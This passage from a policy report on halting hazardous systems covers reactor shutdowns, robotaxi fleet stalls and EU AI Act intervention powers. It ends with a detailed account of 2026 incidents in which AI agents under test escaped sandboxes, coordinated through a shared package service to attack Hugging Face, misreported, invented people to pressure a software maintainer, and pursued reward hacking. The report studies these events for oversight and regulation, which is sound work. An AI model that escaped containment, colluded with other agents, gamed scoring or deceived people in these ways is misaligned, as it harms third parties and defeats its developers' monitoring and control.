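A reactor accident mainly threatens people who live near the plant. Expensive electricity puts a small extra risk on millions of people, and the risk is greatest for old, poor people in cold places. Halting a reactor therefore reduces the danger to one group and increases it for another. The German commission's rule against offsetting victims cannot settle this, because halting the reactor and restarting it both expose people who did not agree to the risk.

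People near the plants have at least received something in return. In August 2025 the government announced that it would extend its financial support for local authorities from those within 10 kilometres of a plant to those within 30, according to *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* (2025). TEPCO promised ¥100 billion for new businesses and jobs around Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

Households with higher heating bills did not get comparable help. Japan already paid energy allowances to the poor, but Neidell and colleagues note that the rates did not change during the period they studied. If people died because they could not afford enough heat, larger payments in cold regions could have prevented some of those deaths without restarting any reactors. The government would have had to identify the households at risk, and some of them might have spent the money on other things.

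This is a good objection to blaming the Japanese deaths on the halt alone, but it does not apply to Germany, where the estimated deaths came from burning coal. Subsidising electricity there would have encouraged people to use more and could have made the pollution worse.

### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had hundreds of driverless taxis in the area. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for an answer.

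Waymo introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was young, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The checks had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they requested checks faster than staff could answer.

Waymo (2026) gives the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. Around 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

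Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA also reports that staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

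#### Why the requests piled up

A check that works for a small fleet can fail for a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten employees answer requests and each answer takes half a minute, so they can handle 20 requests a minute. During a blackout, each car drives for 15 minutes on average before it needs another answer.

A fleet of 100 cars sends about 7 requests a minute and hardly has to wait. A fleet of 800 would send 53 a minute if every car kept moving, so a queue forms. It grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 20 requests a minute. With N cars, A employees, s minutes per answer and T minutes of driving between requests, the average wait is about

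W = N × s / A − T

whenever that is above zero. For 800 cars this gives 25 minutes, and at any moment 500 of them are standing still. In this example, serious queues start at about 300 cars.

The company can shorten the queue by hiring staff or by having the cars send fewer requests. Waymo mainly describes the second remedy. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. In the example, the queue would disappear if each car sent a request only once every 40 minutes. Staff also get an alert when requests suddenly increase, so they can act sooner.

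Having the cars ask for confirmation less often carries its own risk, because the confirmations were meant to stop a car from crossing at the wrong moment. Whether the change makes the streets safer depends on how often employees' answers had prevented a mistake, which Waymo hasn't published.

#### What the stopped cars blocked

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also written on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists the effects on the city. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was in the way of firefighters arriving at the burning substation, and a third blocked a fire crew on its way to a different fire. Seven reports described cars blocking public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

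The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It says its records undercount the incidents and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already in the road.

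Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rule-making needed to address. The city asked for emergency plans that become more demanding as a company's fleet grows. The queue supports the city's position, since a plan that works for a hundred cars may be useless for eight hundred. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had trained more hotline staff, but according to SFCTA it would not disclose how many remote employees it has per car. Without that ratio, outsiders cannot estimate how large a blackout the fleet could handle.

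State regulators also looked into the event. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was writing rules on how responsive remote drivers must be, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. A backup centre would help only if it could work during the same disaster.

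### When a whole fleet stops

Stopping is safe for an uncertain car only as long as most of the others keep moving. If one car stops at a junction, other drivers can usually go around it. But if dozens stop in the same few streets, they can block the streets, and an ambulance may have no other way through.

A similar failure happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. More than 100 driverless taxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction", according to *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and some passengers were afraid to get out. Fortune (2026) reports that people were trapped for up to two hours.

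Police reported no injuries. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), mentions several rear-end collisions and says the cars had lost their connection to Baidu's servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" program that made each car stop where it was. The explanation is plausible but not an official finding. If it is right, this was a common cause failure like the one among Virginia's data centres.

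A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide. It was issuing them again by 23 July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). The Chinese commentary also describes a draft national standard that would require a car to cope by itself when the connection or remote help fails. The standard would address the common cause, but a car would still need to find a better place to stop than the middle lane.

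A car that waits in the road can also drain its battery, and then it cannot move aside even if an employee answers its request. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in San Francisco in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours.

Making the cars less likely to stop is not a general solution. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026). In November, its cars in San Francisco stopped at flooded streets, blocking junctions, and the company paused its service there. Stopping was probably right for a car facing deep water, but the cars needed to turn back or pull over first.

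### What to settle before building a halt

Designers first need to know what happens if the system simply stands still, and how long it can stay that way.

| System | If it simply stops | A safer state | How long that state lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | The fuel keeps producing heat | Shut down with cooling running | As long as the cooling has power |
| Driverless taxi | It may block a road | Parked out of traffic | Indefinitely, if it is not in the way |
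| Ventilator | The patient may stop breathing | Alarm on, with staff pumping air by hand | Until staff can connect another machine |
| Aircraft in flight | It cannot stay in the air | Landed at a suitable airport | Indefinitely, but it must land before its fuel runs out |

Stopping a system passes this test only if the system causes no harm while stopped and nobody needs it in the meantime. Stopping a ventilator fails the test because the patient needs the next breath, and stopping an aircraft in midair fails because it has to keep flying until it lands.

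The designer then has to work out how many units can reach the safe state at the same time. A jet normally has a final reserve of 30 minutes of fuel. If a runway can take one landing every two minutes, about 15 aircraft that are down to their reserve can land there in time. Sending 50 there would be dangerous, even though each pilot was following a sensible instruction. Driverless taxis are limited by parking spaces and remote staff, and the design has to allow for an event that affects every car at once.

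People who depend on a service are not always its customers. The patient waiting for the ambulance in San Francisco had not ordered a Waymo, and an elderly person in Sapporo might never have thought about reactors. If a halt will raise heating bills, support payments should start when the halt does. If stopped cars could block a fire engine, the company needs staff who can move them and who answer a hotline promptly.

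Restarting also needs rules on what evidence is enough, who decides and how many units return at a time. Waymo brought its parked cars back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. A hundred days after Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan, most were still under covers in remote car parks. Japan wrote its new safety rules after its reactors had stopped, and gave local politicians part of the final say over each restart. Hokkaido's power company hopes to restart its Tomari reactor in 2027 and plans to cut household bills by 11% once it does, but work on the seawall is running late.

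## EU law on AI systems that comply and still present a risk

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is largely product safety law. Companies have to show that certain AI systems meet its requirements before selling them, and public authorities monitor the market afterwards. The Act also lets these authorities intervene when they have found no breach.

Suppose several neighbouring regions buy the same software for dispatching ambulances. It sends the nearest free vehicle to each emergency, borrowing from the next region if necessary, and it passes every required test. On a very busy night the control rooms borrow one another's last ambulances, and one rural district has none for three hours, although every copy of the software worked as specified.

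The Act classes dispatch software as *high-risk*, a legal category that depends on what a system is for. The category also includes systems that screen job applicants or score people's creditworthiness.

### Article 82, step by step

A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, first evaluates the system under Article 79. To do so, it needs sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk, which EU product law defines as one beyond what is "considered reasonable and acceptable" for the product's purpose and foreseeable use. A bare possibility of harm is therefore not enough, though it would be under the strict reading of Liu's rule WRSE-02.

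If the authority finds that a high-risk system meets the Act but still presents a risk, it turns to Article 82. The European Commission's *Article 82*, an online copy of the current text, gives these steps:

1. Before making the finding, the authority consults the national body responsible for fundamental rights.
2. It requires the operator, usually the company that made the system, to take all appropriate measures so that the system no longer presents the risk.
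3. The operator corrects every copy it has supplied in the EU, not only those in the country that acted.
4. The member state immediately tells the Commission and the other states which system is involved, what the risk is and what it has ordered.
5. The Commission consults the states and companies concerned, decides whether the measure is justified and proposes others if necessary.

The article sets no maximum period for any of these steps. The operator must act, and the Commission must begin its consultation, "without undue delay". The authority may also set a deadline for the operator.

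Article 82 also does not mention withdrawal or recall, although the corresponding article in the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act named both. An authority that wanted the dispatch software off the market would probably have to rely on its general powers under the EU's market surveillance regulation.

The European Commission's *Article 79* is stricter about time, giving an operator whose system breaks the rules at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator fails to act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country.

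| | Article 79: the system breaks the rules | Article 82: the system meets the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system | High-risk systems only |
| Risks covered | Health, safety, fundamental rights | The same, and other public interests |
| Longest time to correct | 15 working days, or less if other product law says so | None fixed |
| Commission's role | Reviews a national ban if it or another state objects, normally within three months | Reviews every case |

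### How a compliant system can still be dangerous

The distinction between the two articles is less clear than it appears in the table, because one of the Act's requirements is itself about risk. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must list the known and foreseeable risks, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and add any that appear after the sale.

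The provider must then remove or reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible, control the risks that remain, and inform or train users. ISO 12100 follows essentially the same order. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance, which work like rated limits, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable.

A provider that leaves an unacceptable risk in place has therefore usually breached Article 9, and the authority can use Article 79. Article 82 is needed mostly for risks that Article 9 doesn't cover. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information, and it doesn't require the provider to anticipate unforeseeable risks.

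An authority could decide the ambulance case either way. A cap on borrowing is a design measure, so the authority might say that the provider should have included one. The provider could reply that the right cap depends on agreements between the regions, and that nobody could have foreseen the shortage when only one region used the software. If the authority accepted that argument, it could still demand a remedy under Article 82 without first finding anyone at fault.

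### Stopping and blocking by design

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing a system must be able to disregard its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state", a term the Act does not define.

Stopping the dispatch software is safe only if the dispatchers have a list of open calls, the position of each vehicle, and enough colleagues to do the work by hand. The provider can supply the list, but only the ambulance service can supply the staff. Testing the stop button in one control room also shows little about what would happen if ten regions pressed it on the same night.

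A system with a stop button keeps acting until somebody intervenes, so the button is also not a default block. Article 14 comes closest to one in its rule on systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the law considers the rule disproportionate.

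The Act's main default block applies earlier, at the point of sale. A provider may not sell a high-risk system before completing a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this check itself. Article 46 lets an authority override the block and admit a system before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, but only for a limited period and in response to a justified request. This override normally needs the agreement of an outside body, whereas Liu's needs one person's signature.

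Once a system is in use, Article 26 can require an organisation to stop using it even if nobody has broken the rules. If the organisation has reason to think that using a high-risk system according to its instructions may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. An ambulance service that had to suspend its system would need its manual procedure ready.

### Consumer products that met their standard

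The power to act against compliant products is older than the AI Act. EU laws on electrical and radio equipment contain similar clauses. The General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products and has applied since December 2024, presumes that a product is safe in the respects covered by a recognised European standard. Authorities may still act if there is evidence that such a product is dangerous.

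The European toy standard once did not cover small, strong magnets. If a child swallows two, they can attract each other through the walls of the bowel and perforate it. In 2008 the Commission required member states to ensure that magnetic toys carried a warning while the standard was being revised.

An American case shows more clearly how a limit can be wrong. Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, a reclined sleeper for babies, in 2009. The voluntary industry standard later allowed such sleepers to slope by up to 30 degrees, and in April 2019 the company said the sleeper met all applicable standards. A week later it recalled about 4.7 million of them, after more than 30 babies had died. A study for the American product safety regulator then found that only slopes of 10 degrees or less were likely to be safe.

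The company claimed compliance in its own defence, and some of the babies were not strapped in as instructed. But a tired parent leaving a strap undone is foreseeable misuse. Waiting for a revised standard would have kept the sleeper on sale for longer.

### Risks that spread at scale

For *general-purpose models*, which other companies build into their own products, the Act deals with spread directly. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the law, includes the definition of *systemic risk* from Article 3(65). It has three parts:

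- The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build on it to their customers.

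The last part fits a flaw that appears in thousands of products on the same day because they all use one model, which is a common cause failure like the one among Virginia's data centres. It less clearly fits a chain of attacks, in which an AI agent breaks into one company and uses its computers to attack the next, because "across the value chain" may not cover victims who have nothing to do with the model.

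The definition sets no number for how far a risk must spread. It requires a significant effect on the EU market, so it leaves out severe harm that stays in one place. Other laws would probably cover harm like the damage in Groningen, which was confined to one province.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in the systemic-risk category, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers and regulators can estimate that number early, but it doesn't measure how likely a model's harm is to spread.

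Article 55 also requires developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from their development, sale and use. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

#### When a developer judges the risk unacceptable

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed.

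A signatory first defines levels of risk, mainly by what the model can do, and says which levels it would not accept. It must leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people might get round. Suppose a developer will not accept a model that succeeds in 50% of simulated break-ins. If it expects better tools to add 20 percentage points within months, it should act at 30%. The red light at a geothermal well needs a margin for the same reason.

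The developer may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it must reduce them before continuing. It must withhold the model, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and then reassess the risks.

This is a default block, but the developer sets the conditions and judges whether the model meets them. Companies' own thresholds vary, and competition gives each company a reason to set them high.

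#### The Commission's power over a model

The European Commission does not have to accept the developer's judgement. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a developer reduce a risk even without a breach, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. This power is therefore the counterpart of Article 82 for models.

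A company that refuses a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

Article 93 has no deadlines either. Withdrawing a model from sale may still leave the developer running it internally, and a recall cannot retrieve every copy of a model whose files anyone could download.

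### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but kept the original start date for the enforcement articles. The table follows the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

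| Provision | Applies from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, duties for systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Article 93, measures against models | 2 August 2026 | Available |
| Article 79, systems that break the rules | 2 August 2026 | Usable, for example against prohibited practices |
| Article 82, systems that meet the rules | 2 August 2026 | In force, but apparently with nothing to act on |
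| Articles 9 and 14, for listed uses such as dispatch | 2 December 2027 | Not yet binding |
| Articles 9 and 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Not yet binding |

Article 82 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that define them, so until December 2027 there seems to be no system that an authority could legally call high-risk. Other laws partly make up for this. For example, authorities can already use the General Product Safety Regulation against a dangerous consumer product that contains AI.

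Some systems will stay outside the new duties for longer because of a grace period for older designs, which lawmakers explain in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. If a company sells one copy of its dispatch software before the deadline, it may keep selling identical copies afterwards without taking on those duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to leave an old design alone, even if a change would make it safer.

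#### Requests for information, so far

As far as is known, the Commission has used only the mildest of its powers over models, the power to request information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests.

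One topic was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In effect, the Commission was asking companies to show that their models could not escape. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests that year and broken into other organisations. In November the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said she had sent both companies further questions (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Companies must report serious incidents, but she said the Commission had learned of some from the press.

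In early December the Commission said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January, about five months after the incidents came to light. By comparison, Knight Capital's router did its damage in 45 minutes. The Commission can decide whether a model goes back into use, but it acts far too slowly to stop a failure that is already spreading.

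#### Whether the Act covers a test

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the escapes, according to Constantin. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico says the rules do not apply during a test but do apply once the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because it names development as a source of systemic risk. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But if the law starts to apply only when a model escapes, it cannot require a barrier to prevent the escape. The Code of Practice covers development, but it is voluntary.

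### Whether companies can plan

Companies can fairly object that they rely on standards to know when they have done enough. If an authority can demand more from a product that meets every rule, they cannot be certain of that, however much they spend on compliance. A large company can afford to redesign a product after launch, but a small one may not survive the expense. Article 82 makes the problem worse because it does not limit the time or cost of the measures an authority may require.

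The Commission usually reviews what a national authority has ordered, but this safeguard may also be missing for the largest AI companies. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office generally takes the national authority's place when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, the Commission would seem to be reviewing its own order, leaving only the courts as an outside check.

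But standards lag behind hazards, and the Omnibus is good evidence of this. Its recitals give late standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties, by 16 months for the listed uses and a year for AI in regulated products. The American fire test for whole battery units also came years after the fires it responded to. If compliance ruled out intervention, authorities could not act on a hazard that a standard missed until the standard had been revised.

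A product that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* lists shortcomings in such standards among the possible causes of a breach. The Code of Practice offers less protection because, under the Omnibus recitals, codes do not give this presumption.

The case for letting authorities act against compliant AI systems is stronger than the objection to it. Makers of electrical goods have worked under a similar rule for years. An authority has to find that the risk is unreasonable, not just conceivable, and companies normally get at least ten working days to respond before it acts.

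The complaint is stronger when applied to the EU's wording of Article 82. If an authority acts under Article 79 because a standard was faulty, and the Commission upholds the disputed measure, the Commission must start the procedure for challenging that standard. Article 82 has no such step. Adding one would mean that a hazard surprised only one company before the others had a published requirement to address it.

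The postponement is harder to defend. Late standards justify delaying duties when companies cannot yet measure their compliance, but they don't justify suspending the power to act on hazards that the rules have missed. Lawmakers could have postponed Articles 9 and 14 and kept the definition of high-risk systems in force, which would have left Article 82 usable. Companies would have disliked being judged on risk alone, but an authority that found a district without ambulances could have acted before December 2027.

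## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

The escapes that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about happened during safety tests. Before releasing a model, a developer measures how well it can break into computers, to decide what protections it needs. The developer runs the test in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. It also switches off the filters that normally stop the model from helping with attacks, because the filters would hide what the model can do.

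In the last two weeks of July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each discovered that AI agents under test had acted against real people or organisations. Only OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sealed environment. When a model is tested with its filters off, the sandbox has to contain whatever the model tries. Fire laboratories also burn batteries with the suppression off, but they can choose how far the fire is from everything else.

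### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into it while working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. In each one, the agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag.

OpenAI meant these agents to have no contact with one another or with the internet. But they shared a service that supplied software packages and had limited internet access. The agents used it as a message board and reached the internet through it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws.

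The shared service let the attack spread between agents, much as a narrow gap between battery containers lets a fire spread. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that tests AI models, reports that more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined, and some that found the board refused to help. Those that joined did things together that none could have done alone, which testing one agent at a time would not have revealed.

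The agents wanted to cheat on the exercises. Before July, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board were among these. Some of the 198 were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

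#### How far it reached

In its technical report, OpenAI says agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They used an account at another company to store material and took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, to launch parts of the attack. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

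#### How long it went unnoticed

The first message dates from 12 May, during a training run, and agents had gained unauthorised internet access by 26 May. An OpenAI team saw both kinds of activity around that time, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't learn how significant it was.

Staff had a second chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. They traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package service to communicate, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the service. OpenAI closed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later, agents were on the internet again.

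The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the attack began and 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. The company linked the alert to the break-in the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

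OpenAI already had software that monitored the reasoning of many of its models for dangerous plans, but had not connected it to these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

The outside evidence is strongest on what the agents did. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from what they published. They did not examine the early warnings or OpenAI's response, so the account of why nobody stopped the agents in May or June comes from OpenAI alone.

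### Anthropic's and AISI's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, about three months before the review. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

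These models could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier. Irregular, a contractor, supplied their test environment, which was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. According to their instructions, the environment was offline, so the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised that the target was real but continued. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. A third model, which Anthropic was using only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

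Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a check of 1,000 random runs would have had a 96% chance of finding nothing. But four of the six came from a single exercise, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website, so the average gives little idea of the risk in a badly set up test.

In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. At the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults of *alignment*, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The models had explained away evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. This matters for any halt because a company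 can fix a network setting and check the repair, but it is harder to say when a fault that its tests missed has gone.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Because AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, its *Incident Report* (2026) does not count these actions as an escape.

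In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but said that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided and that preventing it had depended on alert people, with no technical barrier as a backup.

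AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The permission was a kind of safety limit, and it stayed in place after the conditions it was set for had changed.

### Nine halts and their triggers

Both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended its employees' access to one model before it understood the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced its main training pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and reported the restart in *Path to Astra* (2026).

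Several of the halts concerned *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and software rewards the successful ones.

| Date (2026) | Developer | What stopped | Trigger | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | OpenAI | Employees' access to a model built for long tasks | Incident: unexpected actions in internal use | Until OpenAI restored limited access | New tests, monitoring and user controls |
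| 20–25 July | OpenAI | ExploitGym, then all training and use of the main model in the attack | Incident: Hugging Face | Open-ended | Separate approval for each use, with isolation and monitoring |
| From 23 July | Anthropic | Cyber tests | Incident: the three break-ins | Briefly for internal tests, several weeks for external ones | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation, and new rules for outside testers |
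| July–August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Incident: the same | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Real-time blocking, and manual review in some cases |
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Incident: Hugging Face | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| July–August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Incident: Hugging Face, alongside early results on its next model, Astra | Until 28 August | Stricter safety and security requirements |
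| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on Astra without the new controls | Capability threshold: OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | Varied by task | Moving the work to an environment with those controls |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Incident: an agent got past internet restrictions | Probably about a month | Stronger containment |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed alignment tests | Still held back on 18 November | None for this version; OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further |

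Seven of the nine halts followed an incident. OpenAI's written threshold was the sole cause of only one, the restrictions on Astra, which had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. The company concluded on the evening of 6 August that Astra might be at the Critical level and announced the restrictions the next day, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

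The same threshold would not have stopped the July tests. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, and describes the main model in the attack as comparable in scale. The levels measure what a model can do with the right tools and access, and do not account for a package service shared by 1,200 agents.

OpenAI also halted GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release because the model failed tests. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by the blog thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI halted the model because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI treated this halt as separate from the training pause, which began after an agent had reached a public chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the decision was part of the normal course of business because users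 would not have liked the model.

OpenAI has probably ended the September pause, since its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, has a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences. Some runs may not have restarted, because the company's latest general account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), still lists pausing training among the steps OpenAI takes when it needs more time.

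#### What the pauses left running

None of these halts closed a whole company. During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, and has given no figure for the delay to its research.

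Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had resumed external tests. Outside testers must now tell a model which targets it may attack, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and watch the run live. These rules address several known causes of the incidents, so they justify a restart better than a few weeks' pause alone would.

In a less visible halt in April, Anthropic had frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It found faults in more than 10% of them, including tasks that rewarded cheating, and required the faulty environments to be repaired before reuse. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly.

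The experiment suggests that pausing to repair training tasks can remove part of the hazard at its source, which is the first step in ISO 12100. It does not prove that faulty tasks caused the July incidents, and Anthropic doesn't think they were the only cause.

### What the written frameworks require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it first published in 2023, puts a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

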